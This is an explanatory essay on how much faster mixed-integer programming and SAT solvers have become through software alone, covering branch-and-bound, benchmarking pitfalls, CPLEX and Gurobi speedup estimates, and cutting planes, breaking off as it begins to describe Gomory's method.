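# Speedups in mixed-integer programming and SAT solvers, and what they suggest about AI progress

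## What do these solvers do, and how is a software speedup measured?

A solver is a program that takes a problem in a standard mathematical form and returns an answer with a guarantee, such as that a plan is the best one or that no solution exists. Mixed-integer programming solvers look for the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send or which factories to move. Satisfiability (SAT) solvers decide whether some combination of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. By some measures, solvers have become thousands of times faster on the same machine. Did that take a few big ideas or many small ones, and can we learn anything from the answer about progress in AI?

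Solvers are useful for this comparison mainly because their speed is easy to test. Language models are harder to compare because they differ in what they can do as well as in what they cost, and repeating an old training run at full scale is expensive. A scheduling problem from 1995 still has the same best solution, so any two versions of a solver that finish have done the same job and can be compared by how long they took. Many old versions still run, and anyone who has them can repeat the comparison, or turn off one feature and test again. This is a reason to study solvers first, but it doesn't show that machine learning behaves the same way, since solvers may be easy to measure precisely because they are unlike neural networks.

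### Mixed-integer programs and branch-and-bound

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is the problem of finding the lowest cost, or the highest profit, that a set of linear constraints allows when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, the release report of an open-source solver, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) write this as minimising $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \ge b$ and $\ell_i \le x_i \le u_i$, with some of the $x_i$ restricted to whole numbers. Here $x$ is the list of unknowns, $c$ lists the cost per unit of each, each row of $A$ and $b$ is one constraint, and $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper limits on $x_i$.

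Dropping the whole-number requirement leaves an ordinary linear program (LP), called the LP relaxation. Solvers can usually handle even very large LPs easily. The relaxation allows every solution the original problem allows, plus others, so its optimum is at least as good as the original's and gives a bound on it.

Suppose a workshop earns a profit of 5 on each table and 4 on each shelf. A table takes 6 hours and 1 board, and a shelf takes 4 hours and 2 boards. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 boards. With $x$ tables and $y$ shelves, the problem is to maximise $5x + 4y$ subject to $6x + 4y \le 24$ and $x + 2y \le 6$, where $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers and not negative.

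The relaxation gives 3 tables and 1.5 shelves, for a profit of 21. No real plan can earn more than 21, but this one isn't possible because shelves must be sold whole. Rounding up to 2 shelves takes 26 hours, which is too many, and rounding down to 1 shelf earns only 19, which is not the best possible profit. Branch-and-bound proceeds as follows.

1. Split the problem on the fractional variable: either $y \le 1$ or $y \ge 2$. No whole number lies between, so the split loses nothing.
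2. Solve the relaxation with $y \le 1$. It gives 3⅓ tables and 1 shelf, with profit 20⅔. The number of tables is now fractional, so split again, into $x \le 3$ and $x \ge 4$.
3. With $x \ge 4$, the relaxation gives exactly 4 tables and no shelves, for a profit of 20. This is a real plan, and the best so far.
4. With $x \le 3$, the relaxation reaches only 19. Discard this branch, since nothing inside it can beat 20.
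5. Go back to $y \ge 2$. Its relaxation reaches only 18. Discard it too.

Solving five linear programs has found the best plan and proved that it is the best. Throughout the search, the solver keeps the best plan found so far and a bound on what any plan could achieve. The difference between that plan's value and the bound is called the gap, and a gap of zero proves that the plan is optimal. Users often stop sooner, with a good plan and a small gap.

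Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published the method in 1960, and R. J. Dakin proposed the two-way split in 1965. According to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012), the first commercial code to use it appeared in the mid-1960s, and its early users included Britain's National Coal Board, which had to choose which mines to close. The computer had only tape storage, so the program followed each branch to the bottom before backing up, whether or not that order was sensible.

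*Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (Maher, Ralphs and Shinano, 2021) describes branch-and-bound as a framework more than a complete algorithm. The choices it leaves open include which variable to split on, which branch to visit next and how to find good plans early. Modern solvers also rewrite the problem before the search (presolve) and add constraints that remove fractional solutions but no whole-number ones (cutting planes). Improvements to any of these can make a new version faster than an old one.

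### Satisfiability and the older backtracking search

A SAT problem has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. Software installation makes a handy example. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ mean "install package A", and so on, with four rules:

- the user needs A or B: ($a$ or $b$)
- A requires C: (not $a$ or $c$)
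- C requires D: (not $c$ or $d$)
- A and D clash: (not $a$ or not $d$)

Trying every combination means up to 16 checks here, and each further variable doubles the number. The older method, DPLL (after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), does better by working out the consequences of each guess. If it guesses that $a$ is true, the second clause can hold only if $c$ is true. The third clause then forces $d$ to be true. But the fourth clause can now hold only if $d$ is false, so the guess fails.

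This chain of forced moves is called unit propagation. Whenever all but one of the entries in a clause are false, the last one must be true. After the failure, the search backtracks, erases everything that followed from the guess, and tries $a$ as false. The first clause then forces $b$ to be true. Only the rule about C and D is not yet satisfied, and guessing $c$ false satisfies it. The answer is to install B alone. If both values of $a$ had failed, the search would have proved that no installation works.

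*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes DPLL as the dominant complete method in the early 1990s. "Complete" means that it can also prove that no solution exists. DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed, so in a large formula it can run into the same contradiction repeatedly in different parts of the search. Clause learning, a later technique, addresses this by storing the reason for each failure as a new clause.

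### Why the tests use real problems

Both problems are NP-hard. Checking a proposed answer to a SAT problem is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast methods for tens of thousands of other problems. MIP is at least as hard as SAT, because any SAT formula can be translated into a MIP. For example, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause (not $a$ or $c$) becomes the constraint $(1 - a) + c \ge 1$. Whether a fast general method could exist is the P versus NP question, which remains open. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

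A formula with 300 variables has about $10^{90}$ possible assignments. Solvers can still find answers because NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the problems people give them are seldom the worst case. Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that SAT solvers could work fine on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP were proved.

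Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes a customer's model with only 51 variables on which the search made no progress in 1.4 days and 32 million subproblems. The difficulty came from something like maximising $x + y$ subject to $2x + 2y \le 1$, where $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers with no upper or lower limits. The answer is 0, but the relaxation gives ½, and every split moves the fractional solution further along an endless line, so plain branch-and-bound never finishes. A solver that first divides the constraint by two and rounds the right-hand side down finishes at once.

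Theory doesn't help much in ranking solvers. Maher and colleagues explain that worst-case analysis cannot distinguish between variants of branch-and-bound, because they all have the same or similar worst cases. The alternative is to run the solvers on a collection of instances. An instance is one particular problem with its numbers filled in.

The standard collection of test problems for MIP is MIPLIB, which dates from 1992 and draws on academic and industrial applications. *MIPLIB 2017* (Gleixner, Hendel and Gamrath, 2021) describes how a committee that included developers of nine solvers reduced 5,721 candidate problems to 1,065, with a subset of 240 for comparing speed. Gleixner, Hendel and Gamrath warn against choosing a solver for a particular job by its average performance on those 240.

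SAT researchers hold regular competitions. The current rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, set 300 to 600 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, and require certificates that a separate program can check. According to the SAT Competition announcement, entrants to the main track must also submit 20 new problems. At least ten of these must take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute but be solvable by the entrant's own solver within an hour.

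The choice of instances biases any measurement, and not always in the same direction. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) notes that problems rarely enter a library if a solver solved them on the first try, so the libraries contain disproportionately many hard cases. But people who build models avoid formulations that current solvers cannot handle, so those are missing. Developers also tune their software on the public sets, which makes newer versions look better than they are.

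### Racing old software against new

To measure software speedups, Bixby ran twelve releases of the commercial solver CPLEX on 1,892 models each, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. He recompiled all the releases for the same type of machine, so faster hardware cannot explain shorter solving times. Fichte and colleagues instead compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one.

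Arbitrary details, such as the order of a MIP's constraints, can still send the search down a different path and change the running time considerably. Hojny and colleagues therefore run every MIP instance with three different random seeds.

The next problem is to turn a heap of running times into one number. Here are three invented instances:

| Instance | Old version | New version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
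| A | 2 s | 1 s | 2 |
| B | 40 s | 10 s | 4 |
| C | 5,000 s | 5 s | 1,000 |

The ordinary average of the ratios is 335, almost entirely because of instance C. Worse, the result depends on which time is divided by which. If we average new time over old time instead, the new version appears to need a quarter of the time, a speedup of only 4. The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ ratios and takes the $n$-th root, which here gives $(2 \times 4 \times 1000)^{1/3} = 20$. The speedup is 20 whichever way the ratios are taken. The geometric mean also gives a halving of time the same weight on an easy instance as on a hard one, which is not always desirable, since saving one second on instance A makes no practical difference.

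The shifted geometric mean deals with that. For times $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ and a shift $s$ it is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}(t_i+s)\right)^{1/n}-s.$$

Adding $s$ to every time reduces the effect of differences between very short runs. The speedup is the old version's mean divided by the new version's. The same running times on the three instances give a speedup of 20.5 with the 1-second shift used in the SCIP report, and about 27 with the 10-second shift used in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on tuning MIP solvers.

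Time limits distort the measured speedup more. Suppose every run is stopped at 1,000 seconds, before the old version can finish instance C. Recording the limit as the old version's time on C lowers the geometric mean from 20 to 11.7. Leaving C out lowers it to 2.8. Recording ten times the limit, as a penalty, raises it to 25. Koch and colleagues warn that an experimenter who can choose both the instances and the time limit can reach any speedup factor by adding problems that the old software cannot solve and raising the limit.

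That is a good argument for also reporting how many instances each version solves within the limit. In the example, one version solves two and the other solves three. This count doesn't require making up a time for runs that didn't finish, and it includes the change users may care about most, which is getting an answer where there was none before. However, it can't be converted into a speedup factor, and it ignores any gain on instances that both versions solve. The SAT Competition ranks its entrants by a compromise called PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved instance counted as twice the limit.

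A speedup across many versions can be direct, comparing the oldest with the newest, or chained, comparing each version with the next and multiplying the results, as Bixby did. The product of geometric means is the geometric mean of the products, so the two figures would agree on one fixed set of instances with one rule for timeouts. They can differ when the set changes between comparisons, as it did in Bixby's test, where each comparison covered only the models that at least one of the two neighbouring versions had solved.

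### Giving credit to single techniques

To separate big ideas from small ones, researchers usually use ablation, which means switching off one technique, rerunning the test, and measuring how much slower the solver gets. If the time doubles, the technique is worth a factor of 2 to that solver on that test set.

Techniques interact, which makes it hard to divide a speedup among them. Suppose a solver needs 100 seconds without techniques P and Q, 20 seconds with either one, and 10 seconds with both. Switching off either one doubles the solving time, so multiplying their measured effects gives a factor of 4, although together they made the solver 10 times faster. If instead neither helps without the other, switching off either one returns the time to 100 seconds. Ablation then gives a factor of 10 for each, and the product is 100, although the actual speedup is still 10. Koch and colleagues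 report both patterns in real solvers, where one simplification of a problem often makes another possible, and when one component is off, the rest often supply part of its effect. They conclude that there is no easy and meaningful way to say how much each feature contributed.

Speedups multiply, so ordinary percentages are a misleading way to compare one technique's factor with the total. The logarithms of speedups add, so a technique's contribution can be measured by its log share, which is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total speedup. In a thousandfold improvement, a technique worth a factor of 100 has a log share of two thirds, and everything else together supplies the remaining factor of 10. Ten successive doublings also give a speedup of about a thousand, and each has a log share of 10 percent. The shares add up to 100 percent only if the factors multiply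 to the total. For P and Q, the ablation figures give log shares of 30 percent each when the two overlap, which leaves 40 percent unattributed, and 100 percent each when neither works alone.

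## How much faster have mixed-integer solvers become on the same hardware?

Published estimates of the MIP speedup from software alone run from about 5-fold to 3.5-million-fold. The studies cover different periods, which explains some of the range. But two estimates, 29,530-fold and 67.9-fold, are for the same two versions of the same solver, and probably for the same runs. That disagreement comes mostly from different ways of handling problems that the old software couldn't finish.

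### Linear programs

Because branch-and-bound solves so many LPs, MIP solvers benefit from any improvement in LP methods. Bixby tracked the LP code in CPLEX from 1988 to 2004 and estimated that better algorithms made it about 3,300 times faster. Computers became about 1,600 times faster over the same period, so the combined speedup was more than five million. For each test problem, Bixby used the time of the fastest of three methods (primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier). The simplex methods move between corner points of the region that the constraints allow, while barrier methods move through its interior. To get the same times, a user would have to run all three or correctly guess which would be fastest.

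Some individual gains were much larger. In slides from 2015, Bixby describes a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints. On a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, the 1988 version of CPLEX needed 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version needed 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version needed 59.1 seconds. The speedup of about 43,500 times came from primal simplex, an algorithm George Dantzig invented in 1947.

LP progress then slowed a lot. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, and that slow LPs prevented about 2 percent of real-world MIPs from being solved. Koch and colleagues compared the best LP codes of about 2001 with those of 2020 and found the newer codes about nine times faster. Individual methods within a given solver had often not become faster, but the fastest option in 2020 still beat the fastest in 2001.

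Given enough time and memory, the old codes could solve every LP in that test that the new ones could. The bigger change was in the size of the LPs that could be solved. In 2008 an LP with 29 million variables became public, and no code could solve it. Christian Bliek solved it with CPLEX in 2009, after a run of 139 days. Newer codes take 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory. This is 200 times faster, but the speedup comes from both better software and a much bigger computer.

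### The CPLEX record

The best-known figure for MIP comes from Bixby's test of twelve CPLEX releases, from version 1.2 (1991), the first that could handle MIPs, to version 11 (2007). Multiplying the eleven speedups between consecutive versions gives a factor of 29,530.

Bixby started from a library of 2,791 real-world models and removed 559 that were easy, 348 duplicates and 22 whose LPs were too hard. The number left is 1,892 in the 2012 paper and 1,852 in the slides. Removing the easy models is reasonable, since nobody can measure an improvement on a model that takes a hundredth of a second, but it also raises the average speedup because easy models have little left to gain.

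One supply-chain model from the slides is an example of a large gain. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, explored 489,870 subproblems and took almost an hour to find the best plan. CPLEX 11 explored 12 and took 0.63 seconds. A faster computer can't explain the drop in subproblems. The planners had simplified this model because the full version was too hard to solve, but CPLEX 11 could solve that version too, in about 100 seconds.

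Bixby's test required access to the old source code. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, describe Bixby as the founder of both CPLEX and Gurobi, a rival commercial solver. They also explain how hard it is for outsiders to repeat old experiments. They wanted to rerun SIP, an academic MIP solver from the 1990s, and still had its source code and a suitable computer. But the computer had no compiler, and SIP relied on CPLEX 5.0, for which every licence had expired. IBM, which by then owned CPLEX, was unwilling to release the old code.

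Later figures come from solver vendors. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues) reports a 55,000-fold speedup for CPLEX up to version 12.2, on an internal set of 1,852 models. Bixby continued with Gurobi, whose first version, in 2009, was about as fast as CPLEX 11 on public benchmarks. He multiplied Gurobi's gains into the total and got 475,000 in his 2012 slides (*1000X MIP Tricks*), 1.1 million in his 2015 slides, and about 1.3 million by 2017. A later chart by Bixby, in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), puts the total from 1990 to 2019 at 3.5 million.

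These totals are less reliable than they look. Bixby put the speedup from Gurobi 1.0 to Gurobi 5.0 at a factor of 16.2 in 2012, 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017. The software was the same each time, but a different collection of models or a different test machine could have caused the drop. Each total comes from multiplying many speedups together, so an error of this size in every one would change the total enormously.

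### The same two versions, compared directly

Andrea Lodi published a comparison of CPLEX 1.2 and CPLEX 11.0 in 2010. Koch and colleagues report that the geometric mean speedup in that comparison was 67.9 times over 1,734 models. Lodi also found that, within 30,000 seconds on the same hardware, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0 percent of 1,852 models and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1 percent. The versions, the time limit and the count of 1,852 models all match Bixby's slides, so both sets of figures very likely come from the same runs.

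How can one set of runs give both 29,530 and 67.9? Here is a small invented case with three versions of a solver, two models and a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| B | no result | no result | 10 s |

Version 2 solves model A 100 times faster than version 1. Neither version solves model B, so Bixby's rule excludes it, and the speedup for this step is 100. Version 3 takes as long as version 2 on A, but it solves B in 10 seconds, while version 2 reached the 1,000-second limit. The ratios for this step are 1 and 100, and their geometric mean is 10, so the chained speedup is 100 × 10 = 1,000. Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives a ratio of 100 for both models, and therefore a speedup of only 100.

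The whole difference comes from dropping B in the first step. If B were kept with a ratio of 1, that step would show a speedup of 10, and the chain would also come to 100. Dropping B in effect assumes that it sped up as much as A, although neither version in that step finished it.

That assumption could be right. Version 1 might have needed a year to solve B, and version 2 only a few days. The direct comparison misses any such gain because it counts version 1's time on B as 1,000 seconds, however long the full run would have taken. The direct figure is therefore a lower bound on the speedup for models that the new version solves. This matters a great deal in Lodi's comparison, because CPLEX 11.0 solved more than half of the 1,852 models that CPLEX 1.2 could not, and nobody knows how long CPLEX 1.2 would have taken on any of them.

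Models that neither version solved probably also pull Lodi's average down. CPLEX 11.0 solved about 1,240 of the 1,852 models, but the average covers 1,734. If those 1,734 come from the same collection, hundreds of them must have gone unsolved by both versions and entered the average with a ratio of 1. Without them, the direct speedup would be roughly 360, assuming that CPLEX 11.0 solved nearly every model CPLEX 1.2 could. So 67.9 is almost certainly too low. The 29,530 figure depends on an assumption that can only be checked by running software from 1991 for years.

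The choice between the two affects the popular claim that software has done more than hardware. Bixby likes to ask audiences whether they would rather have today's solver on a machine from 1991 or a solver from 1991 on today's machine. On the 2015 figures, today's solver on the old machine is about 400 times faster. The 2012 slides give a 2,000-fold gain from machines since 1991 and a 475,000-fold gain from software. If we replace 29,530 with 67.9 and keep Gurobi's 16.2, the software gain falls to about 1,100-fold, which is less than the gain from hardware.

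### The best solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues' 2022 study avoids the chain and covers three commercial solvers, CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, rather than one company's product. For each MIP, the researchers compared the fastest result from CPLEX 7.0 and Xpress 14.10, released in 2000 and 2002, with the fastest from CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, released in 2019 and 2020. The study isn't fully independent, because one of its four authors worked for the maker of Xpress and three vendors supplied old versions.

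Researchers call this imaginary solver, which always picks the right program for each problem, the virtual best solver. It is a reasonable measure of a whole field because solvers with the same average speed can differ greatly on single problems. In the first tests for MIPLIB 2010, the three main commercial solvers had roughly equal average times, but on some problems the fastest was 1,000 times faster than the slowest. Koch and colleagues report in their slides that in the tests for MIPLIB 2017, the virtual best solver solved more problems in 2 seconds than the virtual worst solver did in 4 hours.

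Koch and colleagues took the MIP test problems from three editions of MIPLIB, leaving out those that the new solvers could not finish in six hours and those too easy to time. Old and new solvers could both solve 105 of the remaining 339 problems within a day on the same modern computer. On those 105, the new solvers were about 50 times faster by the shifted geometric mean, or 22 percent a year for 20 years. The slowest problem that the old solvers finished within the day took the new ones less than three minutes.

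To measure the speedup from hardware alone, Koch and colleagues ran unchanged software on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine, an eight-core Intel i7. On 33 problems, the barrier LP code of CPLEX 7 ran 21 times as fast on the i7 on average, with speedups ranging from 16 to almost 47. They also tested a special simplex code for network problems, which seems not to have changed between CPLEX 7 and CPLEX 12, since both versions take exactly the same number of steps. Its average time on 16 problems fell from 1,146 seconds on the Pentium to 56 seconds on the i7. When other programs kept the rest of the i7 busy, the average rose to 121 seconds, making the hardware speedup about half as large.

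Software therefore contributed a factor of 50 and hardware a factor of 20, for a total of about 1,000. For LPs the total is about 180. The split between software and hardware isn't exact, because the new solvers could use either one processor core or eight, whichever was faster, while the old MIP codes could use only one. Any gain from the extra cores counts as software in this test, although it depends on hardware that a user in 2001 didn't have.

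Speedups also vary widely around the averages. Koch and colleagues report the combined hardware and software speedup for some individual problems, comparing the old solvers on the Pentium III with the new ones on the i7. The solution time for nw04 fell from 54 seconds to 1.62, a factor of 33, and hardware accounts for most of that. The time for neos-1171737 fell from 32 hours to 2.67 seconds, a factor of almost 44,000. Dividing by 20 to remove the hardware gain leaves a software speedup of about 2,000.

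### Problems that the old solvers could not solve

A speedup of 50 leaves out what Koch and colleagues consider the main result. Of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, 149 defeated all the old solvers even with a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers could solve all 149, with a geometric mean time of 104 seconds, and they needed less than ten minutes for 123 of them. (One passage of the paper, and the slides, have 156 instead of 149. The accompanying 62 percent fits only 149.)

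It is tempting to turn this into a speedup as well. A day divided by 104 seconds is about 830. But that figure depends on the time limit. To show how widely such figures can vary, Koch and colleagues calculated the "speedup" on the MIPLIB 2017 set in several ways, with limits of one hour and 24 hours and with different penalties for unsolved problems:

| Time counted for an unsolved problem | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
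|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

Every cell uses the same solvers and problems. In the cell with 8,125, each failure of an old solver counts as a 100-day run. The figure of 37 is fairly close to the speedup of 50 that Koch and colleagues found on problems both generations could solve, but this is partly luck, since a different mix of solvable and unsolvable problems would also have changed the 37. Koch and colleagues recommend reporting the speedup on problems both generations can solve and, separately, the share that only the new solvers can solve.

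Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so giving them twelve times as long added few solutions. A machine twelve times faster would have had about the same effect. Koch and colleagues argue from this that faster hardware mostly reduces the time needed for problems that solvers can already handle, and that solving the rest takes better algorithms.

Algorithmic progress may even make it harder for MIP solvers to benefit from new hardware. Most new MIP techniques are meant to reduce the number of subproblems, ideally to one. The old solvers solved 2 of the 339 problems without splitting them, and the new ones solved 25 that way. But new processors gain most of their power from extra cores, which mainly help by working on many subproblems at once. A single core was fastest on four of the 13 problems that took the new solvers more than half an hour. On those four, the first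 LP took most of the time, leaving little search to divide among cores.

MIPLIB's records also show old problems becoming solvable, though here faster computers helped too. Its curators call a problem easy if a leading solver can solve it within an hour on a current PC. When the 2003 edition appeared, 22 of its 60 problems were easy, and by the end of 2010, 41 were. In their 2022 paper, Koch and colleagues list five problems from that edition, including t1717, that still had no proven optimum. Yuji Shinano had run t1717 on 103,680 processor cores and improved the best known solution several times, but did not solve the problem.

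Practical models outside the public sets are also often difficult. Bixby's 2015 slides include a test of Gurobi 6.5 on 3,550 models with a limit of 30,000 seconds. Gurobi solved 75 percent to proven optimality and found a solution within 10 percent of the bound for another 14 percent. It found no solution for 107 models.

### Why harder problems show larger speedups

In nearly every study, the speedup is larger for problems that used to take a long time. In a 2004 study, Bixby and four colleagues compared CPLEX 5.0 (1997) with CPLEX 8.0 (2002) on 758 MIPs. Koch and colleagues report that the geometric mean of the speedup was about 12, but that the average was 528 on problems that took the older version more than 27 hours. Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling continued the comparison up to CPLEX 12.5 (2012) and found an average speedup of 4.71 on 2,928 models. On models that had been hard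 for CPLEX 8.0, the average was as high as 78.6.

Linear programs show the same pattern. Between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on average across 677 of them, and more than 20 times faster on those with over 500,000 constraints.

Much of this must be real, because a solver that needs one second for a problem has little time to save, while a better bound early in a long search can remove millions of subproblems. The 4.71 figure is also an underestimate, because CPLEX 8.0 hit the 10,000-second limit on 732 models and CPLEX 12.5 on only 87.

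But some of the pattern can come from how people choose the hard problems. Suppose two versions of a solver are equally good, and each takes either 10 or 1,000 seconds on any problem, at random and with equal probability. If we look only at the problems on which the old version took 1,000 seconds, the new version will take 10 seconds on about half of them and 1,000 on the rest. Its geometric mean will be about 100 seconds, so it will look ten times faster even though it is no better.

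The 2004 study chose its hardest group by the old version's time, so its 528-fold speedup probably partly reflects this effect. If a problem instead counts as hard when either version was slow on it, lucky and unlucky runs cancel out in the invented example, and the speedup is correctly 1. Hojny and colleagues use this rule for SCIP, grouping problems by the longer of the two solving times.

### Tuning and luck

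Tuning to public problem sets makes newer solvers look better than they are. Koch and colleagues note in the MIPLIB 2010 paper that it also tends to favour models already known to be solvable, so they added a large group of problems that no solver of the time could solve.

Bixby's 2012 slides give a good example of tuning a solver to a public test set. The markshare problems are a small family in MIPLIB that normal branch-and-bound handles very badly, although they have fewer than 100 yes-or-no variables. Gurobi's developers added a special method for models of this form, and the solving time for one of them, markshare_5_0, fell from 1,347 seconds in Gurobi 4.0 to 0.74 seconds in Gurobi 4.6. The speedup of about 1,800 times is real for anyone with a markshare problem, but it is very weak evidence about other models.

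Changing a solver's settings can also raise its score without any new algorithm. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis* (2023) describes how a team adjusted the settings of CPLEX 12.9, released in 2019, for an internal set of problems that included MIPLIB 2017. The adjusted version solved 232 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems, more than any other solver in the comparison. Since the team tuned on those same problems, we can't tell how well the settings would do on new ones.

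Tuning could also bias a comparison between old and new solvers. Koch and colleagues ran every solver with its default settings. They point out that the old defaults were probably worse, so an expert user in 2001 might have got better performance from an old solver than they measured. But an expert in 2020 had many more settings to adjust.

A single odd problem can distort an average even when nobody has tuned for it. Bixby describes a small improvement to the way Gurobi splits problems that cut the time for one model from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.01 seconds, a speedup of at least a million times. The typical model affected by the change sped up by about 1 percent. If nothing else changed, the one extreme model would raise the geometric mean speedup of a 100-model set by 15 percent, but that of a 2,000-model set by less than 1 percent. Koch and colleagues, who ran the SIP experiment,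 say that researchers need several hundred problems or more to detect small changes in performance.

Solving times also vary with trivial details of a problem, such as the order of its constraints and variables. To test whether newer solvers are less sensitive to these details, Koch and colleagues made ten copies of each problem that both generations could solve, each with its constraints and variables in a different random order. They scored how much the number of subproblems varied between copies, with zero meaning no variation. The average score was 0.138 for the old solvers, while the new ones averaged 0.070 on a single core and 0.114 on eight. The processor adds more noise because its clock speed changes with the load, and differences of 25 percent between measurements were not uncommon. This variation is too small to cast doubt on a 50-fold speedup, but it could easily hide the gain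 from a single release.

### Has progress slowed down?

Totals over different periods are hard to compare, so here are the direct comparisons again with each speedup converted to a yearly rate:

| Solvers compared | Period | Test set | Speedup | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 1991–2007 | 1,734 models | 67.9 | 30% |
| CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 758 models | 12 | 64% |
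| CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 2,928 models | 4.71 | 17% |
| Virtual best, old and new | 2001–2020 | 105 models | 50 | 22% |

Progress was unusually fast around 2000, a period that includes the release in which CPLEX adopted decades of unused theory at once. After that, solvers seem to have sped up by around 20 percent a year. The difference between 17 and 22 percent probably means little, since the test sets are so different and timeouts lower the figure for 2002 to 2012. The chained Gurobi figures suggest much faster progress after 2009, but they share the problems of all chained figures, and a vendor produced them.

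SCIP has detailed public results for the years since 2020, although its own developers run the tests. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2021), version 8.0 was 1.17 times as fast as version 7.0 by the shifted geometric mean. Version 8.0 solved 1,478 of 1,708 test cases, and version 7.0 solved 1,445. On the cases both versions could solve, the newer one was only 1.12 times as fast, so part of the overall gain came from newly solved problems. The improvement reached 52 percent on problems that took more than 1,000 seconds.

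The next release brought almost no gain in speed. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) reports that version 9.0 solved 19 more instances than version 8.0, but that average times were nearly equal. Version 9.0 was 6 percent faster on instances that took at least one version 1,000 seconds or more, but 1 percent slower on instances that both solved, even though it explored 17 percent fewer subproblems on those. The developers had fixed many bugs, and some of the fixes slowed the solver. Users might still prefer version 9.0, because a solver is supposed to guarantee its answers.

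Results for an academic solver don't measure how much Gurobi or Xpress gained over the same years. They are also weak evidence about LP codes, where there are signs of new activity. In their slides, Koch and colleagues complain of very little progress in open-source LP solvers and name HiGHS as the first to challenge CLP, an older code. In 2020 none of the leading LP or MIP solvers used graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs suit calculations on dense tables of numbers, while a solver's tables consist almost entirely of zeros. GPU-based LP methods have appeared since, and they could speed up a part of these solvers that had hardly improved since 2004.

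## How do cutting planes and presolve work, and what is lost without them?

In ablation tests, cutting planes and presolve are usually the most valuable parts of a MIP solver. In two tests of CPLEX versions from around 2000, switching off all cuts made the solver 33 and 54 times slower, and switching off presolve made it 8 and 11 times slower. These factors are probably too high for an ordinary collection of models, but switching off any other part slowed the solver by at most a factor of 3 in either test. Both techniques bring the LP relaxation closer to the real problem, so branch-and-bound can discard more subproblems early.

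### How a cutting plane works

Suppose we want to maximise $x_1+x_2+x_3$ subject to $5x_1+5x_2+5x_3 \le 9$, where each variable is 0 or 1. Setting two variables to 1 would make the left side 10, so at most one can be 1, and the best value is 1. The relaxation allows fractions, such as $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.8$, so its best value is 1.8.

Dividing the constraint by 5 gives $x_1+x_2+x_3 \le 1.8$. The left side is a sum of whole numbers, so it can't lie between 1 and 2, and we can round the limit down to get $x_1+x_2+x_3 \le 1$. This new constraint is a cutting plane. It removes every solution whose sum is between 1 and 1.8, but no whole-number solution. The relaxation's maximum is now 1, which a whole-number plan also achieves, so the gap is zero and the solver doesn't need to branch.

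Branching would also have solved such a small problem quickly, but the difference can be enormous on larger ones. For example, the constraint $2x_1+2x_2+\dots+2x_{101}=101$ on 101 yes-or-no variables has no solution, because the left side is always even. But the relaxation still has fractional solutions until the search has fixed at least 51 of the variables, so plain branch-and-bound has to work through more than $10^{15}$ subproblems. Dividing the constraint by 2 proves immediately that there is no solution, because the variables would have to sum to 50.5, which isn't a whole number.

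Rounding also works on combinations of constraints. Fukasawa (2010), in *Gomory Cuts*, gives the general rule for problems in which every variable is a non-negative whole number. Multiply each constraint in $Ax \le b$ by some non-negative number, add the results together, and round everything down:

$$\lfloor uA \rfloor x \le \lfloor ub \rfloor,$$

where $u$ is the list of multipliers. Rounding down the coefficients on the left is safe because it can only make the left side smaller. The left side is then a whole number, so rounding down the right side is safe too.

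The workshop that makes $x$ tables and $y$ shelves had the constraints $6x+4y\le24$ for hours and $x+2y\le6$ for boards. If we multiply the first by 1/8 and the second by 1/4 and add them, we get $x+y\le4.5$. Since $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers, we can round this down to $x+y\le4$. When we add this cut, the relaxation gives 4 tables and no shelves, for a profit of 20. That is the best plan, and finding it takes two linear programs instead of the five that branch-and-bound needed.

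### Gomory's recipe

The multipliers 1/8 and 1/4 look like a lucky guess. Ralph Gomory found a way to get them from the solved relaxation.

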